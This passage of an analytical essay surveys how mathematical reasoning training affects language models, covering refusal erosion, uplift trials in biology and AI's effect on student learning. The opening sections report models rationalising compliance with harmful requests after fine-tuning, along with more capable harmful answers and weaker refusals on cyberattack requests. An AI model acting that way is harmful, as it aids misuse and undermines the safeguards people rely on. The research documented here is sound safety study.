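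To check that these excuses helped cause the model to comply, Yong and Bach stopped it each time it wrote one and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. They also measured two patterns in the model's internal activity, one associated with complying and the other with seeing a request as harmful. The original excuses raised the first by 3.1 on their scale and lowered the second by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed neither by more than 0.2. This fits the idea that the habit of working at length is part of the problem, because the long reasoning that helps a model find a clever proof can also lead it to a bad decision.

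Other experiments found much smaller effects. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, trained eight open models on three sets of mathematics problems and counted a response as harmful only if it gave substantial help. Plain arithmetic raised the share of harmful responses by about one percentage point on average. Multi-step word problems raised it by about five, with individual models ranging from no change to a rise of 14 points. In a control experiment where models only had to copy parts of the same kind of text, the share didn't change. The reasoning therefore seems to matter, not just exposure to mathematical language.

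The style of the reasoning mattered more than its length. When Yan and colleagues edited the worked solutions to include lazy habits, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess, harmful responses became more common in all eight models. With those habits edited out, harmful responses became less common in five of the eight, although the solutions were about as long. A developer could use this finding to choose better training data, but it also means that training on a dataset with correct answers and no harmful content can still make harmful responses more common.

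*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that, in small open models, refusals mostly survive training on grade-school mathematics and weaken more after training on general instructions. If so, mathematics isn't an especially risky subject to train on. Almost any further training, including on mathematics, can weaken refusals.

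### Reinforcement learning and refusals

The effect on safety also depends heavily on the training method. Cho and colleagues compared models before and after mathematical or programming training on five sets of harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses by about 25 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered it by about three. They conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning maintains safety.

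The average fell because of two models that had started from a specialised mathematics model with very weak refusals. That starting model gave harmful responses to 63% of the requests in the largest set. The other four models all got slightly worse on that set. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model went from 9.9% to 15.7% harmful responses, a small rise compared with that of s1.1, which had the same starting point and reached 50.3%.

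Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why reinforcement learning should be safe. They treat a model as choosing among several lines of reasoning, each with some chance $s$ of ending in a safe response. Training multiplies the probability of each line by a weight $w$, which is larger the more often that line earns the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The chance of a safe response to a given request then changes by at most

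$$\frac{|\text{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and $\mathbb{E}[w]$ is the average weight. A reward for right answers in mathematics pays nothing for any response to a harmful request. All the weights for that request are therefore equal, the covariance is zero and the model stays exactly as safe as it was.

The derivation is valid, but it treats every request separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns on an algebra problem can change how it responds to a question about poison. The formula leaves out this possible effect, which is what we wanted to know about. The experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that the spillover from reinforcement learning is usually small.

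They also conflict a little with Yong and Bach, who list two models trained by reinforcement learning among those that lost their refusals. Neither model is a good test of reinforcement learning's effect. One had first gone through imitation training, which could have caused the loss. The other, the 14-billion-parameter model from Huan and colleagues' experiment, began as a base model without the usual training to refuse, so it may have rarely refused to begin with.

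### More capable help when a model does answer

Counting refusals misses part of the harm, because some harmful answers are much more useful than others. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two DeepSeek reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on, using only harmful questions that both models in a pair had answered. Two automatic graders rated the reasoning models' answers as more helpful to the person asking, and those answers tended to be more detailed and better organised.

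The same study included simulated attempts to trick a person into revealing information. On a scale from 0 to 5, the graders gave DeepSeek-R1 a 2.89 for skill at manipulation and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, a 2.17. In the smaller pair, the reasoning model also scored higher, 1.96 to 1.61.

This evidence is only suggestive. Automatic graders tend to give high scores to long, neatly structured answers, even though a neat answer about something dangerous can be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was also trained on much more than mathematics. But the evidence points in the direction one would expect from the results on science and programming. Better reasoning makes a model more useful to people with good intentions, and there is no obvious reason it would help only them.

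A more capable model can also refuse fewer harmful requests of a particular kind. DeepSeek-R1 responded safely to 51.6% of a broad set of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for DeepSeek-V3. But it responded safely to only 7.4% of requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 14.6% for DeepSeek-V3. A single safety score would not show this drop, and the cyberattack result matters more for a model that is good at programming.

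### Restoring refusals and what it costs

A developer who notices the damage can repair much of it. Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on its original 1,000 problems plus 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests. The share of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of accuracy in mathematics or science. In about 37% of its safe responses, the model still made excuses for complying but refused anyway.

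Safety repairs made after reasoning training have sometimes harmed reasoning more. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that teaching direct refusals to two finished reasoning models lowered each model's reasoning accuracy by about 15 points. A gentler set of safety examples lowered accuracy less but also restored less safety. The loss of accuracy gives developers who compete on benchmark scores a reason to skip the repair or do it half-heartedly.

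Later work has reduced the loss of reasoning accuracy caused by safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss to safety examples written by other models or by people, which pull a model away from its own way of reasoning. Rewriting the examples in the model's own style kept the safety gains and, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one set of examples and 21.2% on another. This fits Huan and colleagues' finding that models lose more ability when they imitate someone else's solutions than when they learn from their own attempts.

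Reinforcement learning can also make models safer. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), it made a 7-billion-parameter model safer and slightly improved its reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains refusals with verifiable rewards, the same kind of signal that made the models good at mathematics. It also adjusts each update to interfere as little as possible with reasoning.

So restoring refusals no longer seems to require giving up much ability, but someone has to choose to do it. A university group that trains a downloaded model on olympiad problems may never test its refusals, and a person who intends to misuse the model has no reason to restore them.

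### From small open models to frontier models

Nearly all the controlled experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and most of those models date from 2024 or 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, and their developers train them differently, so the numbers won't apply to them directly.

The results on refusals are the least likely to apply to large AI companies' models. After training a model on mathematics, these companies usually test it, add safety training and test it again before release. In tests by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, responded safely to 80.9% of the requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 7.4% for DeepSeek-R1. More recently, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 refused all the code-breaking tasks in CryptanalysisBench. A model can be strong at mathematical reasoning and still refuse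 firmly, at least when its developer works at it.

The results on ability probably extend to frontier models. A frontier model has more knowledge of other subjects than a small one, so better reasoning can draw on more. The side effects may also be smaller. In the two families that Huan and colleagues tested at both 7 and 32 billion parameters, the larger model lost less on everyday tasks, though two pairs are limited evidence. But frontier companies already train their models directly on science, programming and sometimes security, so training on mathematics could add quite little, and nobody outside those companies can measure how much.

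The evidence applies most directly to people who download a strong open-weight model and train it further. The best of these models are only months behind the closed ones and already contain a lot of knowledge that could be dangerous. Further training on mathematics could improve such a model's reasoning about all of that knowledge and, if the method is imitation, remove many of its refusals. The people who train it might sincerely describe it as a mathematics model, but before publishing it they should also test it on other tasks, including requests that it ought to refuse.

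## Spillovers into science

Huan and colleagues found that training a model on mathematics improved its answers to science exam questions. In research, nobody knows the answer beforehand, and in most sciences a calculation is only the beginning. By late 2026 the best models are extremely good at the calculations, which helps scientists and could also help people who want to use science for harm. But outside mathematics and theory, both groups still have to test whether an idea works in the physical world.

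### Calculations in theoretical physics

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 problems related to current research, each with an unpublished answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. Many contributors started from one of their own recent papers and changed the problem so that the published answer no longer applied. One problem, for example, moves a calculation about a kind of black hole from five dimensions to four. A solver has to understand the original paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, which took one of that paper's authors about a day.

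OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, solved 49 of the 50 problems. The whole set cost $116, or about $2.30 per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web search, both models solved 46, so they had apparently memorized much of the literature. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, solved only 27 and 21. In this field, at least, someone who downloaded either one would get much less reliable help.

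Several of the answers from the model Astra looked wrong at first, until the experts found subtle errors in their own answer key. Once they had corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case.

The test has some limits. Each model ran only once, and some contributors had used AI to work out their solutions, so a few answers could have leaked. Chandra and colleagues also describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends known results by known methods. Every problem has a checkable answer, and by Wei's argument models should be strongest on such problems. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing and extending physics papers, warns that a matching number doesn't establish that the reasoning is valid.

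AI agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because a clear calculation appears only late in a project, after someone has found a question worth asking. In their experience, agents have poor taste in questions and don't readily switch to an easier one when they get stuck. They admit they can't quantify this.

### Too many proofs to read

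Mathematicians have the opposite problem, as they now have more results than they can read. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of papers in mathematics and theoretical physics. In a post on Planet Musings (2026), a site that collects science blogs, the physicist Matt Strassler found many of the results interesting and a few apparently important. But he complained that most of the papers were too long and technical to be useful, and that there are too few experts to verify them all. An anonymous early-career mathematician on the same site had solved enough open problems with GPT Pro in a month to release ten papers that semester, but didn't want to write that many or review everyone else's.

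Careful review takes many people. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to just ten problems (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). Seven of the ten received a passing grade across the four systems tested. Nobody could organise such a meeting for every batch of several hundred papers.

Scientific American reports that mathematicians worry AI proofs contain subtle errors that are hard to spot. Formal proof can take over much of the checking, but a proof checker doesn't show whether a theorem is interesting or why it is true. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of principles by mathematicians, lists understanding as well as certainty among the things a proof should provide.

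In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for a two-day summit on research in the age of AI. Their working groups covered the evaluation and publication of research, coordinated action, open-source tools, formal proof, and collaboration with AI companies. In a post on Planet Musings, the organisers highlight the recommendations on review and hiring. They urge mathematics departments to adopt what they can immediately and to begin rethinking how they evaluate research in the longer term. The organisers concede that many of the changes may temporarily add to faculty workload, but think the changes are especially important for students and young colleagues.

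Changing how departments hire seems sensible, because a long list of papers no longer shows much about the person who submitted it. More careful review is harder to arrange because it takes expert time, which is already scarce. The shortage of readers also affects security. Defenders may miss the danger if nobody reads a paper like OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which turned out to matter for lattice cryptography. An attacker, meanwhile, could have a model search hundreds of papers for something useful.

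### More ideas than experiments

In most sciences, experiments are the scarce resource. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half used it every day. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

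Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its outputs. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. The figures rest on the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, led the study. The researchers also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

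Usage records suggest that much of the savings comes from reading and writing. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific use. Faster literature reviews probably give biologists more ideas, but they don't speed up experiments that depend on how fast cells grow.

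A protein-design project at Anthropic shows how far the number of AI-generated designs can exceed the number tested. According to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Claude produced 318,000 designs in 64 hours. After filtering, a laboratory tested 211 of them, about one in 1,500, and 17 bound to their targets.

Models are also much worse at deciding what to test than at calculating. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. The model sees everything the scientists knew at the time and must choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra, which had a near-perfect score in physics, met only 40.8% of the criteria. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so a model could lose marks for a different but equally good choice. Still, one-sentence hints showed that the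 models often had the necessary knowledge and failed to use it.

### What a dangerous project needs besides calculation

A harmful project in biology or chemistry runs into the same bottleneck. A model may help with the planning, but then the person needs materials. Some of these come only from suppliers who may ask questions, and the work also requires equipment and somewhere to use it. The need for materials is an even greater obstacle in nuclear physics. As CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out, no model can give an ordinary person enriched uranium. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.)

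Lab work also takes manual skill. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* describes an enormous gap between having instructions and carrying them out successfully. Biologists fill it with tacit knowledge, the know-how they gain by watching others and failing many times. Much of it is hard to put into words, so a language model can't have learned all of it from text.

The person also has to find out whether each step worked, and the evidence is often unclear. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, mentions failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as part of ordinary work. A step may fail because the plan was wrong, a material had gone bad or the step was done incorrectly, and the person must work out which before trying again.

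Being able to test each step makes a long project much easier to complete. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds half the time. Someone who can test each step as they go repeats only the ones that fail and needs about 20 attempts in total. If the only test comes at the end, all ten steps have to succeed together, which happens about once in 1,000 tries. The speed of the tests matters too. Twenty attempts might take a few minutes on a computer, but would take about nine months if each took two weeks.

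### How evaluators define uplift

Uplift is how much an AI model adds to what a person could do with the tools already available. CSIS compares it to adding rungs to a ladder. A government laboratory starts with most of the rungs in place, so a few more might be enough to reach a harmful result, while a novice with the same model might still be far from it. An estimate of uplift therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies who the person is, what they are trying to do and what tools they could already use.

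In a controlled trial, researchers randomly divide people into a group with the model and a group without it. The simplest measure is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{\text{success rate with the model}}{\text{success rate without it}}.$$

A risk ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 2 means the model doubled the success rate. Some trials report an odds ratio instead, which compares successes with failures in each group and can make an effect look larger.

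Measured uplift also depends on the comparison group. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people given Claude Fable 5 with people given the older Opus 4.6 as they tried to make an AI training program run faster. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the improvement from one model to the next, not the total benefit of using AI. The task was also easy to study because anyone can time a program, whereas measuring uplift in a biology laboratory takes weeks.

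### Trials with novices in the laboratory

In the largest public trial, which lasted eight weeks, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble laboratory work with viruses. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters turned off, and 76 to use only the internet. Neither group was taught the techniques.

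Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The risk ratio was 0.79, but with so few successes the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but even this difference could have been due to chance.

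The researchers combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further on average before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if much of the difficulty is in handling things correctly.

The trial is weak evidence against a moderate effect and better evidence against a very large one. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the low rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. The participants also had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to combine the steps into one project, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether a novice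 could complete the whole project alone.

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, makes the result less reassuring. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, concentrating on a task that began with choosing which supplied pieces of DNA to join. People can make that choice entirely at a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the model group with choosing correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

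But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had begun their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models' advice had often been bad, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial today could well show more uplift, but how much more is uncertain, because people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the lab work.

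Models already gave novices a large uplift on biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices answering biology questions and solving programming problems with and without models. Models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The reported effect of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while the success rate rose about 3.4 times. Models made no clear difference on one set of long-form virology questions. CSIS cites another study in which a model multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan by 4.7, but that study tested only the writing of plans, not laboratory work.

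These trials leave out trained biologists, who might benefit most because they can spot bad advice, ask better questions and carry out the work. There seem to be no comparable public trials of experts in the laboratory, but research projects give some idea of what experts can do with AI. CSIS describes one in which researchers used specialised models to design thousands of complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed experts, specially adapted models and a lot of laboratory work, all of which a novice would lack.

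### Why a costly check protects

Zitnik and colleagues contrast mathematics with biomedicine in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026). In mathematics, checking is so quick and cheap that a model can generate huge numbers of solutions and keep the best. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and the result may not settle the question. They regard this as an obstacle to good research, but it also makes misuse harder.

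If each design has a chance $q$ of working, and making and testing one costs $c$, the average cost of finding one that works is

$$\frac{c}{q}.$$

For the thief with the unreliable factoring model, $q$ was 0.01 but $c$ was practically zero. Suppose a model's laboratory designs also work one time in a hundred, but each test takes two weeks and costs $1,000. Finding one that works by testing them one at a time would take nearly four years and $100,000 on average.

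Misuse is limited more when answers are hard to check than when they are easy to check, because an attacker who can't easily check them wastes time and resources on each of the model's mistakes. This is the opposite of the claim that checkable answers limit misuse. By Wei's argument, difficult checks also slow down training.

The pattern of actual harm fits this. CSIS notes that AI has increased the threat from cyberattacks sooner than threats in other areas, partly because training favours skills that are easy to validate. But cyberattacks also need no special materials, so we can't tell from them whether that or easy validation matters more. Propaganda is a slightly better test because it needs no special materials either, but its effect on people is slow and difficult to measure. CSIS thinks that meaningful political influence remains difficult even with AI. This gives some support to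 the argument that misuse is harder when results are difficult to check, although a propagandist also needs an audience, which is itself a resource.

Expensive testing protects least against harmful methods that are already known to work, because someone else has already tested them. It also does less to stop governments and rich organisations, which can run many tests at once, and it delays vaccines and medicines too.

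The protection also shrinks as models become more reliable. If half of a model's designs worked, the search in the example would take a month and $2,000, at the same cost per test. In the protein project, 17 of the 211 designs tested worked, or about one in 12, which is already well above one in a hundred. That was a harmless task with expert help and careful filtering, so the rate doesn't carry over to other projects.

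### Automated laboratories and simulation

Cheaper tests would weaken the protection more directly. Automated laboratories, in which robots carry out the experiments, could eventually lower the cost of testing and replace some of the manual skill. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can automate only a few kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. They can also be prohibitively expensive. But companies are working on these problems, and 机器之心 describes a new service that gives AI systems access to real laboratory checks.

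Simulation is closer to the quick checks of mathematics. A program that predicts whether a design will work can screen thousands of candidates before any laboratory tests, and it doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose one design in 1,000 works, and a simulation passes 90% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones. More than 98% of the designs that pass would still fail in the laboratory, but the average number of laboratory tests needed to find a good one would fall from 1,000 to about 56.

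Good simulations need good data, however, and Hall reports that data for large or complex experiments is hard to get. A simulation can also give wrong results with high confidence when it models something unlike the data used to build it, and only an experiment will reveal the mistake. Better simulation therefore reduces the number of physical tests but is unlikely to eliminate them soon.

Physical tests also help defenders because they often involve other people. A company that makes DNA to order can check what a customer has requested, and a laboratory service can ask who wants an experiment and why. A thief, by contrast, can test the factors of an RSA key without anyone's cooperation. CSIS recommends that governments preserve physical barriers like these and extend screening to public and private laboratories. It also notes that the US government's update to its framework for screening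 DNA orders, due in August 2025, is late. A group with its own automated laboratory could avoid some of this scrutiny, but it would still have to buy the robots and materials from someone.

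## Spillovers into education

Answers in school mathematics are far easier to check than those in laboratory biology, and a student can check most of them in seconds. If an exercise asks for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, and an AI tutor answers 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, the student can see that the x and y terms match those of the original line, so the two are parallel. Substituting the point gives −4 − 9 + 13 = 0, so the line passes through it. A wrong answer would fail at least one of these checks, so the tutor can hardly mislead a student who does both.

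But a checkable answer is also well suited to copying. A student can confirm that it will earn full marks before handing it in, and a teacher who sees only the final line can't tell whether the student worked it out. With an essay, the teacher might notice that the writing isn't in the student's usual style.

### An experiment in Turkish classrooms

The exercise comes from an experiment by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, described in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. They ran it in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey, using OpenAI's GPT-4. A journal published the study in 2025. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students solved practice problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. Both the practice and the exam counted towards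 their grades.

The researchers randomly assigned the classes to three groups. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, which would usually solve a problem on request. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with added instructions to give hints but never the full solution. For each problem, teachers supplied GPT Tutor with a correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

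The table shows results as percentages of full marks. Each AI group's figure is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's tool.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with students who had a textbook, those using GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice, with no clear difference on the exam. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm, but its users apparently learned no more than the textbook group despite their higher practice marks.

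Bastani and colleagues conclude that most of the harm came from students copying GPT Base's answers. Students most often just asked it for the answer. During practice, its arithmetic slips lowered their marks about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although they knew enough arithmetic to notice the slips. GPT Base's errors in reasoning on a practice problem had no detectable effect on how its users did on the matching exam problem, even though it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times.

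This is a problem for the error version of the claim, which assumes that people will check an answer before acting on it if checking is easy. Many of these students could have checked and apparently didn't. Even if every answer had been correct, students who copied them would still have missed the practice. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

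The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment can't show how long the harm lasts. GPT Tutor was given both the correct solutions and an instruction to offer hints, and the experiment didn't test these separately. The evidence of copying suggests the hints mattered more.

### When students choose their own tools

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied students' AI use outside an experiment. They used up to 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary-school students in a Chinese county to compare those who started using AI with those who never did. About six months after starting, students scored 18% higher on homework and spent 45 minutes on each assignment instead of 64. They scored 20% lower on monthly closed-book exams, and 22% lower in mathematics and science. Among students who had started at least two years earlier, AI use lowered college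 entrance scores by an estimated 18% and high-school entrance scores by 24%.

The losses were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who finished their homework faster than even the fastest students without AI, which suggests that AI was doing it for them. AI users who spent as much time on homework as non-users got similar exam results.

Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so some may have started using it because they were losing interest in school. The researchers answer this objection fairly well by pointing out that the two groups had nearly identical scores before the AI users started, and that only five students without AI ever had a comparable fall. Still, the effect is startlingly large, at roughly 0.7 standard deviations, while tutoring programmes raise scores by about 0.3 on average. The result needs to be confirmed in other places before anyone relies on its exact size.

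Some American evidence supports this. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares word problems with graph problems, using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but a graph problem is much harder to hand over because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students and 31% among high-school students. Fifth-graders, who have less freedom to use AI on their own, showed no change. On college placement tests, the gap appeared only when students were unsupervised.

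Students' results also depended on supervision. Relative to graph problems, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. Odds are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a right answer, so a student who used to be right 80% of the time had odds of 4. A 25% fall brings the odds to 3, or 75% right, and an 85% rise brings them to 7.4, or 88% right.

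FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes the supervised result as a drop from about 80% to about 60%, but a drop that large would cut the odds by more than 60%. The study's estimate is smaller and imprecise, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers couldn't see what else was on the students' screens, so they inferred AI use from the pattern of scores. Other explanations are hard to think of, because scores rose on only one kind of problem and only when nobody was watching.

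### Hints, checks and teachers

AI tutors designed for teaching do better than general chatbots, at least in the short run. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. A human expert wrote the messages in some chats, while in others an AI model drafted them and an expert checked each one before the pupil saw it.

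After a chat with the AI, pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a pre-written hint. The advantage over human tutors could be due to chance, but the advantage over hints is fairly secure. Only five of the 3,617 messages the AI drafted contained factual errors. The experts still changed about a quarter of the drafts, most often because the AI kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience, a problem no answer checker would have caught.

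*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human tutors on a much larger scale, using the GRE, an American exam for graduate-school applicants. The 2,383 participants took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test with new questions. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, an effect statistically equivalent to that of human tutoring. One open-weight model cost about seven cents per session, while a human tutor costs around $75 an hour. But the second test came right after the lesson, as it did in Turkey.

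The evidence for lasting gains in mathematics is thin. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and withholds answers, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who practised on the Khan Academy platform with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year over those in ordinary remedial classes. Earlier research suggests the platform would produce about the same gain without AI. Nearly every student tried the tutor at least once, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The paper also cites a trial in eleven schools in Ghana, where an AI mathematics tutor on WhatsApp produced a gain of about 0.36 standard deviations. Those lessons were additional to normal classes, so extra time on mathematics may explain part of the gain.

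In a follow-up experiment in the same Tennessee district, described in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tried to get students to use the help. They gave more than 6,000 students a practice session on a platform with or without an AI tutor, and required half of the students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. This rule was meant to make copying an answer less useful, because the student would still have to answer the next question.

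The rule made students much more likely to reach three in a row, but on its own it didn't improve their results on a test a week later. Students with both the rule and the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on one practised topic than those with the rule alone, but the gain was only marginally significant. The tutor also slowed students down, so they reached fewer of the later questions.

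One longer trial did find a clear gain, but in programming. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors* reports on a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same chatbot, and for some of them an algorithm also used their conversations to choose the next practice problem. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others on a final exam taken without AI. The result shows that choosing problems this way helped, but the trial didn't test whether the chatbot itself did.

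Together, these trials suggest that an AI tutor should withhold the answer and work from a teacher's solution. The tutor also seems to help more if it steps in when a student makes a mistake, rather than waiting to be asked. These measures don't improve the AI's mathematical ability, which is no longer the main difficulty at this level.

### Homework, exams and competitions

Strömberg and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of American upper-secondary students said they had used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025. In the Chinese county, about 80% of students used it by June 2025, most often for mathematics. Cheating is harder to measure because students may not admit to it. Rismanchian and colleagues cite surveys designed to encourage honest answers, in which 20% to 34% of college students said they had used AI to cheat.

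Copying on this scale makes homework a poor guide to what students know. Suppose 60% of a class understand a topic. Those students get a homework problem right 90% of the time, and the others get it right 20% of the time. A right answer then raises the chance that a student understands the topic from 60% to 87%. Now suppose 80% of the students who don't understand the topic copy a correct answer from an AI. A right answer then raises the chance only from 60% to 62%, so the teacher learns almost nothing from it.

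The 74's *The end of homework?* (2026) reports that teachers across the United States are reconsidering homework or giving it up. Supervised exams restore some of the lost information, as the ALEKS results show. *Navigating the Harms of LLMs in Education* (Behmanush, 2025) also recommends oral exams, in which a teacher can ask why a step works. They suit mathematics well, because a student who has memorised a copied solution will usually struggle to explain it, but they take a lot of a teacher's time. There seems to be little evidence yet on how widely schools use them.

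Mathematics competitions have also moved towards supervision. In March 2026 the Mathematical Association of America held the country's two olympiads at official sites for the first time, choosing 29 institutions to host about 600 students. The student newspaper El Estoque reported in *Allegations of cheating cast doubt on the integrity of elite academic olympiads* (2026) that the association had already shortened the time window for these contests in 2024 and used AI to look for anomalies.

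It is unclear how much of the cheating in competitions involves AI. Tatler's *Losing Meaning*, from another student newspaper, reports that more than 250 students got perfect scores on a recent AMC 12A, an early-round contest where the number had rarely exceeded 30. Students have blamed leaked papers and a market in stolen answers, which could explain the jump without any AI. But a leaked paper used to be of little use without someone who could solve it quickly, and a model can now do that in minutes.

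### Access to help and loss of skill

The best argument for AI in mathematics education is that good help has always been scarce. Oreopoulos and Low note that intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year, while their programme cost about $15. For a student whose parents can't help with algebra, the benefit of a patient tutor at that price could far outweigh the harm of a classmate copying homework.

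The Khanmigo trial shows the weakness in this argument, since most students with access to the help rarely used it. Students who want help can also choose a tool that just gives them the answer. Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* notes that carefully designed tools are often less popular for this reason. But it also reports that, compared with a standard worked solution, 78% of students preferred a method that made them answer at each step.

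Others worry that people will slowly lose skills. The World Bank blog post *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, prompted by the Chinese study, treats students' unguided use of AI as a possible threat to a country's future workforce. The published version of the Turkish study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, adds that people need their own skills because AI makes mistakes and they have to check its outputs.

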